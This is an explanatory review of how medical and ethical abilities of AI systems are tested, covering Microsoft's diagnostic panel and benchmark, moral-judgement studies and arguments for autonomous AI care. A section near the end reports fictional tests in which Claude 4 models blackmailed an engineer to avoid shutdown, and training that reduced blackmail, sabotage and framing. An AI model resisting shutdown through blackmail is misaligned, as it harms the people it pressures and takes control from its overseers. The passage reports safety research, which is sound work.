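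A language model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers the requests. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only when the contestant asks for it. It does not interpret results and rejects vague requests, so a contestant has to order a specific blood test rather than "blood work". Another model, the judge (o3), scores the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's doctors checked the judge on 112 answers and disagreed with it on five, four of which they thought it had scored too strictly.

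Microsoft also built a contestant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO. It makes one language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it.
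- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel chooses the next question, test or diagnosis. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. The panel linked the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake to possible scurvy, tested the patient's blood for vitamin C and made the correct diagnosis. In another case, from the preprint, the o3 model alone spent $3,431 on tests, including a brain scan, and wrongly identified an antibiotic as the cause. The panel asked the patient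 about drinking hand sanitiser and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

Science published the study on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts the method with most medical AI, which takes in all the symptoms and results at once. Running on GPT-5, the panel diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly. Generalist doctors got about 36% right with reference materials and about 22% without. In Microsoft's second comparison, on 325 emergency patients, the panel scored about 80% and the doctors about 47%.

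Most of the lead over doctors comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone got 78.9% right, about 43 percentage points more than the better-equipped doctors, and the panel added another 4.3 points. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, makes the same point, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel's benefits were limited on the emergency cases. The panel helps weaker models more. Across the models in the 2025 preprint, it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, but the gain for o3, the strongest of them, was small enough to be chance.

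The best models had also stopped improving much on this test. In 2025, o3 alone had scored 78.6%, almost the same as GPT-5 a year later. Perhaps the remaining cases depend on details that the simulation reproduces poorly, in which case even a much better diagnostician would not score far above 85%.

### Cost per correct diagnosis

SDBench also adds up what each diagnosis would cost. It charges $300 for each visit to a doctor, during which the contestant can ask any number of questions, and prices the tests from a large American health system's 2023 list. To compare contestants that differ in both accuracy and cost, one can divide:

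cost per correct diagnosis = average cost per case / share of cases diagnosed correctly

| Contestant | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 | about $13,100 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 | about $10,700 |
| Panel, no budget | 83.2% | $5,430 | about $6,500 |
| Panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 | about $2,800 |

In the last row, the panel is given the estimated price of each test and can cancel the test. Its tests cost less than half as much as the doctors' and led to more than twice as many correct diagnoses. The panel seems to help mainly by cutting costs, because it spent about a third less than GPT-5 even without a budget.

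The ratio is flawed because it ignores the consequences of a wrong diagnosis beyond the cost of the tests. A doctor who talked to each patient once, ordered no tests and guessed right 15% of the time would spend only $2,000 per correct diagnosis. That is less than any row in the table, even though 85% of the patients would get the wrong answer.

The cost of each additional correct diagnosis is more useful to a hospital choosing between the two versions of the panel. Per 1,000 patients, the version without a budget would diagnose 23 more correctly and spend $3.19 million more, or nearly $139,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying to find a curable cancer but not an untreatable condition. The difference in accuracy is also only seven of the 304 cases, so it may be due to chance.

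All these cost estimates are rough because they leave out travel, doctors' time spent writing reports and the upkeep of scanners, and because prices vary a lot between hospitals. Running the AI adds little to the cost, at about 15 cents a case in 2025.

### Generalists without colleagues

For the 2025 preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders to the gatekeeper, as the AI did, and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, because a search might have revealed the answer in the original articles, which are online. On average they diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly, and the best doctor got 41%.

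The later comparison shows how much the test's rules affect the scores. Doctors with reference materials scored about 14 points higher than doctors without them, a bigger gain than GPT-5 got from the panel. Doctors on a ward can also consult colleagues and, increasingly, AI.

The choice of generalists is a more serious limitation. The journal picks these cases because they are hard, and a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, repeats a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, and none took part. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could master the full range of cases, and leave open whether it is fairer to compare an AI with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

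Microsoft's comparison is roughly the right one for a patient in a remote clinic, who may have access to one generalist and nobody else, but it cannot support a claim to have surpassed medicine as a whole. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and Suleyman called the result an important step towards that goal. Since he has described medical superintelligence as expert-level diagnosis, the obvious next step would be to compare the system with experts. A fair test might give each case to a generalist who could consult three specialists and take as many days as a hospital normally would.

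The doctors in the preprint also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI attempted all 304. This difference did not help the AI, which tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. Microsoft had kept the 56 hidden from the developers, and most appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization cannot explain the 2025 results. Newer models' training data could include information about these cases. Memorization is much less of a concern with the emergency patients, whose records are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

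Doctors scored very differently in the two emergency studies, while AI scored about the same. In Boston, at admission, the two doctors listed the right diagnosis for 79% and 70% of patients, and the AI did so for 82%. In Microsoft's study, the doctors scored 47% and the AI 80%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the patients, grading and tasks all differed. The Boston doctors read a record that colleagues had compiled and could list five diseases. The doctors in Microsoft's study had to get each fact by typing to a language model and then commit to one answer. These doctors may be worse than AI at choosing what to ask, or they may only be worse at diagnosing through a chat window, which few doctors have ever had to do.

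### Invented test results and no healthy patients

Contestants often ordered tests that the original patient never had. At first, the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but contestants could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented.

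Someone who orders an unusual but sensible test now gets a result, though it may not match what the real patient's test would have shown. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis when it generates the result. If the patient has a tumour that raises calcium levels, the gatekeeper might generate a slightly high calcium reading, and a contestant who noticed would have a clue that was not in the published case.

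Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis. With no leaks in 508 replies, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The doctors in the study made about 14 requests per case, so at that rate a hint could appear in as many as one case in 12. That is far too few to explain the AI's lead, especially since the doctors would receive hints too. Reviewers might also miss a subtle hint, such as a slightly high reading. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines the problem in several simulators, including a gatekeeper modelled on Microsoft's, using real hospital admissions for which researchers have the actual test results.

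In the text-only format, the gatekeeper describes a rash in clinical language, so neither the doctors nor the AI has to recognise it. The doctors cannot see or touch the patient, while the AI receives accurate findings from a physical examination it could not have carried out. The accuracy of the Leeds program for abdominal pain fell by more than 20 points when it used findings from junior doctors instead of experienced surgeons. MAI-DxO's accuracy could fall similarly if it had to rely on what a frightened patient typed into a phone.

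SDBench also contains no patients who are healthy or whose symptoms have a harmless cause. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure the false-positive rate. The emergency cases do not fill this gap, because the patients were ill enough for a hospital to admit them.

This omission could favour a contestant who always suspects something rare and keeps testing until it turns up. That contestant will often be right on the journal's cases. But most people who see a family doctor about tiredness have no serious disease, and the contestant would order expensive tests for all of them. Even the panel with a budget spends $2,241 on a case, which would come to more than $2.2 million for 1,000 tired patients. It might well stop testing sooner with easier patients, but SDBench cannot show that. False alarms would lead to further tests, some of them risky. The number of false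 alarms would depend on specificity and prevalence, as in the airport example.

### Weak differential diagnoses

According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that leading models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at generating a differential diagnosis. Their study appeared in JAMA Network Open in April 2026.

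A doctor needs the differential diagnosis before most of the results are in, because it determines which tests to order and which dangers to rule out. If a patient's chest pain turns out to be a strained muscle, a model that immediately answered "strained muscle" would get full marks for the final diagnosis, even though it was reckless not to consider a heart attack.

This is compatible with the Boston results. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit to any list that contained the right disease, even if it left out other serious possibilities. When they counted dangerous possibilities, the model had no significant advantage over doctors. Microsoft's judge scores only the final answer. But ordering the test that confirms scurvy in SDBench requires considering scurvy first, so models that solve four-fifths of the cases must be fairly good at finding the right hypothesis, though they may be less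 good at listing the other possibilities.

Rao and colleagues summarise each model with a score called PrIME-LLM, based on its accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests. The five results form the corners of a polygon, and the score is the polygon's area as a share of the largest possible one. If the corners lie on evenly spaced spokes, as on an ordinary radar chart, the formula is:

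score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

Here r₁ to r₅ are the five accuracies. A model with 90% in four areas and 30% in the fifth would score 0.594, while a model with 78% in every area, which is the same average, would score 0.608. The score is meant to reward balanced ability, but it barely separates these two models, although the first would be dangerous in its weak area. The score also depends on the order of the spokes. If two areas are at 30% and the other three at 90%, it is 0.45 when the weak areas are next to each other and 0.38 when they are not. The separate result for differential diagnosis is therefore more informative than the combined score.

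### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where Brodeur and colleagues found their 76 emergency cases. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. One aim is to see whether it can help identify the patients who need attention first. 박 reports that the study has begun, but Microsoft has not published any results.

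Such a study could fill several of the gaps in SDBench. It would include people with minor complaints, so researchers could count false alarms. The facts would come from patients, who forget things or leave them out, and no gatekeeper would have to invent blood test results. The doctors could examine the patients, which would make them a much stronger comparison than doctors at a keyboard.

Such a study would need to be large, because the most important mistakes are rare. Suppose doctors at triage miss 10% of seriously ill patients, the AI misses 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. By the standard formula, a study in which both assess every patient would need about 440 seriously ill people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one patient in 20 is seriously ill, the study would need nearly 9,000 patients in total. A smaller study could still measure how often the AI raises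 a false alarm, because most patients are not seriously ill.

Even a large study of this kind would provide little evidence about rare diseases, because too few emergency patients have them. A better triage score also would not prove that patients benefit, since a doctor who misses something at triage often finds it an hour later. To measure the benefit, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who see the AI's assessment or to doctors who do not, and compare how many recover.

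## 2024 to 2026: tests of AI moral judgement

Researchers have mostly tested AI on ethics by asking people to rate its answers, because moral advice has no agreed measure of success like the number of patients who recover. The models have done well in these ratings. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff calls their moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human", because they have learned from far more text than anyone could read.

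### The Moral Turing Test

In a Moral Turing Test, a judge tries to tell a machine's moral statements from a person's. A machine could fail by giving better answers than people do, so the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge only says which answer is morally better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave ten short scenarios to the model and to 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, and asked why each act was or was not wrong. In one scenario a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs, and in another someone wears a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers selected the best student answers but used the first answer GPT-4 gave. Then 286 American adults compared each pair of answers on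 ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written half of them.

The table gives GPT-4's average lead on eight of these qualities. The lead is the number of pairs in which a participant preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which they preferred the student.

| Quality | GPT-4's lead over ten pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| "I agree with this more" | 2.10 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
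| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | none |

A lead of 2 means winning about six pairs and losing four, if the participant always has a preference. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test by a modest margin. It failed the other version because, once participants knew that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified the chatbot's answer more than half the time.

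About 70% said word choice had helped them, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the students', even though the researchers had told it to be brief. The same features could have raised its ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, argues that style was the cause. The scenarios were also easy. Almost everyone thinks armed robbery is wrong, so in such cases participants were comparing explanations, not verdicts.

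### GPT-4 against a newspaper ethicist

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025. In one, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other people. The other used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers hard ethical questions. Nine hundred people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

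Most of these raters had no training in ethics. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited 100 people online, 69 business students and 18 experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have memorised them, and showed it one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style. When participants rated one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, GPT-4 and Appiah scored about the same. When they saw both, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time (59.6% for the online group, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the business students). Only 11 experts made this choice, so their result could easily be due to chance.

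The online group's 60% is close to the six pairs in ten that GPT-4 won against undergraduates. If ratings mainly reflected moral expertise, GPT-4 should have had a much smaller lead over a professional philosopher than over undergraduates. The comparison is rough because the questions and measures differed, but it suggests that participants were partly responding to something else, such as clear and confident prose.

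Meincke and colleagues also tested whether people would accept advice from an AI. Among 642 participants, one group saw only the dilemmas and preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice with the sources named and preferred Appiah's 53.2% of the time. A third group read the advice without the names and preferred Appiah's 46.3% of the time. Reading the advice therefore reduced the preference for a human much more than hiding the names did.

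### Why a high rating does not make advice correct

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average opinion of online workers, who may read quickly, over Appiah's careful judgement. His objection is weaker against the expert panel, but McGrath's problem of identifying moral experts still applies to it.

People can also find bad arguments convincing. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers, which influenced the participants' judgements. The two recommendations cannot both be right, so people were influenced by at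 least one that was wrong.

Training makes the problem worse because companies commonly use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train it. A test based on ratings therefore measures something the chatbot was trained to do. It can fairly show whether people like the advice, but it is a weak test of whether they should follow it.

### Omission bias and yes–no bias

Consistency is easier to check, because researchers can detect opposite advice on the same case without deciding which answer is right.

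In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four experiments of this kind. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the main models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers also recruited three groups of people for comparison. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a summary of the work, gives the group sizes as 285, 474 and 491.

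Researchers looked for two biases. One was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing regardless of the outcome. In some cases, the altruistic choice requires no action, as when you stay in a job you hate because it helps many people. In others, it requires doing something. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both kinds of case. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it did not.

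Yes–no bias is a tendency to give one of the two answers regardless of the question. The researchers worded questions about everyday conflicts in two opposite ways, roughly "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to do this?" The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people, but ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. A user could therefore get different advice by rewording the question.

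So leading models of 2024 did worse than ordinary people on a test that does not depend on anyone's moral opinions. Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without that training had neither, and nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that companies had caused the biases by trying to make the models behave in ways that the companies and their users considered good. If he is right, the same training may have made the models' advice more popular and less consistent.

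*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger test, covering eight models and 218 dilemmas, each written in two forms. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first form, a friend can kill it painlessly but is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die quickly in the second, although its condition is the same.

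| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

(The figures in brackets are the models' sizes, in billions of adjustable numbers. The table leaves out two Qwen models.)

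Random answers would be consistent half the time, and the two smallest models in the table did worse than that. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and Llama 70B was the most consistent overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but often made the opposite mistake of recommending action both times.

These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because Lee and colleagues chose contentious cases. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas on which the answers disagreed. The average omission bias was 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all their dilemmas. The contentious dilemmas also produced more omission bias than random ones in five other frontier models, so the problem affects large, recent systems too.

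The design is also flawed because "no" always means doing nothing. A model that answered "no" to every question, regardless of its content, would score 100% for omission bias. Since Cheung and colleagues found that most models lean towards "no", some of what Lee and colleagues measured may be yes–no bias. They could separate the two biases by also asking whether the driver should let the friend go ahead, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

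Asking a model to state the relevant moral principle before answering reduced omission bias, while asking it to answer, argue against that answer and then decide increased it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which starts with a hasty "no" tends to spend the rest of its reasoning justifying it. In a hospital, the same bias could lead a model to advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but against scheduling one for an identical patient.

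### Moral competence and moral performance

Consistently right answers can still be a matter of luck or habit. In 2026 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a stricter standard in *Nature*. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where one of the researchers works, cites the allocation of donated organs as a decision that would call for evidence of competence.

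Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, Ms Adams and Mr Brown, who differ only in how long they have waited. Hospital policy gives priority to the longer wait. A test could put the case to a model in three versions:

| Version | A model that goes by waiting time | A model that picks whoever comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Adams comes first in the text and has waited longer | Adams | Adams |
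| The waiting times are swapped | Brown | Adams |
| Only the order of the names is swapped | Adams | Brown |

Both models answer the original case correctly, so a test of performance cannot distinguish them. The other two versions can, because the right answer should change when the waiting times change but not when the order of the names does. A model that guessed would get all three versions right one time in eight, but would get ten versions right only about one time in a thousand.

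Models respond to details as trivial as the order of names. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' choices, and concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models do not hold up.

The kidney test needs people to agree on which facts matter, which is often easier than agreeing on a verdict. It would not help with the two patients who need the same intensive-care bed, because the dispute there is about how much weight to give survival and how much to give extra years. A model could consider both, respond sensibly to every change in the numbers and still weigh them differently from the hospital. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also want researchers to assess a model's reasoning, and they criticise existing tests for focusing on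 whether its verdicts match people's.

### Clinical ethics and predicting what a patient would want

Tests on medical cases have been small. In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, a physician, an ethicist and a medical student gave five chatbots three clinical scenarios, about robotic surgery, withdrawing care and letting a chatbot make decisions on a patient's behalf. They found the chatbots valuable but unable to make independent ethical decisions. Three scenarios are too few to show how often a chatbot would give bad advice, or whether an ethics consultant would do so less often. In another study, Balas and colleagues gave GPT-4 a range of medical ethics cases. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno discuss that study in *Large language models in medical ethics* and call such models "useful but not expert".

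When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. This is one question in clinical ethics whose answer researchers can check. They describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still speak for themselves, ask which treatments that person would accept, and ask a relative to guess the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies and found that relatives and other representatives guessed correctly 68% of the time.

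The next year, the same researchers estimated that a simple rule would be about as accurate as asking relatives, much as Meehl would have expected. The rule is to assume that patients want life-saving treatment whenever it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed "patient preference predictor", which would use the preferences of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and records. Their paper only proposes the method, so it gives no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68%.

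Overall accuracy could also be misleading. Suppose 75 out of 100 patients would want a treatment. A predictor that always answered "treat" would be right 75 times, but wrong about all 25 patients who would refuse. Relatives who were right about 68% of each group would make more mistakes in total, but they would recognise 17 of the 25 refusals. Which is better depends on how bad it is to treat someone against their wishes compared with letting someone die who wanted to live. Predictions cannot settle that. Some patients might also prefer their family to decide, even if the family is less accurate.

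### Whether good moral reasoning leads to good conduct

All of these tests concern what a model says. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that gives excellent moral advice and behaves badly, and something similar has happened on a small scale. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning in one such test. The model called its plan "an ethical gray area" and noted that it could count as blackmail, but decided that its assigned goal came first and went ahead.

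Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct this with extra training. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional situations that could lead it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
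| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% or less |

In both sets of temptation examples, the AI always did the right thing. The sets differed mainly in how much it reasoned about ethics, and the set with more ethical reasoning worked far better. This fits the DeepMind proposal's claim that a model's reasons help predict its future behaviour.

The advice examples are the most interesting for ethics because they were unlike the test. The person asking had the dilemma, and the AI only had to discuss it. Even so, a small set of them matched the results of a set of temptation examples 28 times its size, and the model also behaved better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), misbehaviour was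 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Training models directly on temptations reduced misbehaviour in the test but not on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A hospital that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

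Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only certain situations and that the methods might work less well on more capable models. Even if a model behaved well in every one of 300 independent test situations, its true rate of misbehaviour in situations of that kind could still be as high as 1%. The result would also be little guide to how the model would behave in a different kind of situation, such as having to obtain consent from a patient when it had only ever discussed consent with doctors.

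## 2025 to 2026: whether AI should treat patients without doctors

An AI that treated patients on its own would have to obtain their consent as well as diagnose them. In autonomous AI care, an AI decides on the diagnosis or treatment and no clinician approves each decision. The best-known argument for it appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, make three claims:

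1. AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks and corrects it makes the results worse.
3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.

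They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready by 2030 for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows. They do not expect it to take over surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures, which robots cannot yet perform alone.

Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and a former White House health adviser. Two of his three co-authors have money at stake. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla also discloses a stake in his son's primary-care start-up, where doctors supervise AI assistants. The JAMA article predicts that AI will stop needing this supervision, but he could profit with or without it, as long as medicine uses more AI.

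### Evidence on the five tasks

The diagnostic scores come largely from tests like Microsoft's, in which the doctors had no colleagues to consult. The main evidence on gathering information is a study of AMIE, a conversational system from Google. Actors played patients in 159 simulated consultations, and specialists rated how well AMIE and a group of doctors questioned them. The specialists rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint and 85% for taking a medical history, compared with 50% for the doctors on both. As in Microsoft's test, the doctors had to work by text chat.

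For chronic disease, Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin using a voice-based AI. These patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial had only 32 patients, and adjusting insulin follows fairly simple rules. An assistant available every day could achieve much of this improvement just by adjusting the dose more often than a busy clinic does.

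The JAMA article concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a more basic objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that hospitals spent decades improving measurable steps in care, such as how often doctors followed a guideline, and found that patients did not always do better. All five tasks in the JAMA article are steps of this kind.

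In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reported on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the model than among those without it. When asked afterwards, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they felt no better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

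Ranji cites a later randomised trial in Kenyan primary care with a similar result. The AI improved the way clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure, the trial's main outcome. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. Both studies tested AI as an assistant, and nobody has yet run a comparable trial of AI treating such patients alone.

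### Doctors who override the AI

The second claim is the most surprising, since a second opinion should help. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (the unpublished ones that o1-preview later attempted), and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4, little different from the 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

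Part of the explanation is probably that the doctors didn't know how to use the model. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, but the doctors had no training in using it. Goh's group got a better result in a 2025 trial with 92 doctors and five cases about how to manage a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

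Larger reviews support the second claim more clearly. Medical Economics describes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments with human-AI teams, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. Adam Rodman, a Harvard doctor who worked on Goh's trials, has drawn a similar conclusion about diagnosis. But the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Towards a Medical Superintelligence* reports that he also found AI helped doctors with communication, such as telling a patient about a medical error.

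One cause is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Grove and Meehl described the same habit in clinicians who overrode formulas.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake and follow AI advice that is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six cases with an AI available, but for half of the doctors, three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The AI suggested ALS,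 which is fatal, and cited a test result that was not in the case. Doctors given the flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. In an earlier American study of 457 clinicians, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased model.

So doctors reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard than it looks. But removing the doctor would not have helped the woman with the drooping eyelids, because an autonomous system that made the same mistake would have told her that she had ALS.

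A doctor who overrides an AI improves the results only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 patients, and she overrides it for 12 of them. If she corrects four of its mistakes and replaces eight correct diagnoses with wrong ones, the team is right about 86. She can help even if she is less accurate than the AI overall, as long as she is more accurate in the cases where she overrides it.

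The total also gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is. If the four mistakes the doctor corrected were missed heart attacks, and the eight she made were sprains mistaken for other minor injuries, the patients would be better off with her even though the team's score was lower. The experiments in the reviews mostly measured performance on a task, so they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

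### When patients describe their own symptoms

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter, a doctor who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts much of the JAMA argument. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He originally objected that patients do not usually know which facts matter, citing a 2026 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford.

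Bean's group gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where the patient should seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any method they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The chatbots alone chose the right place to seek help 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

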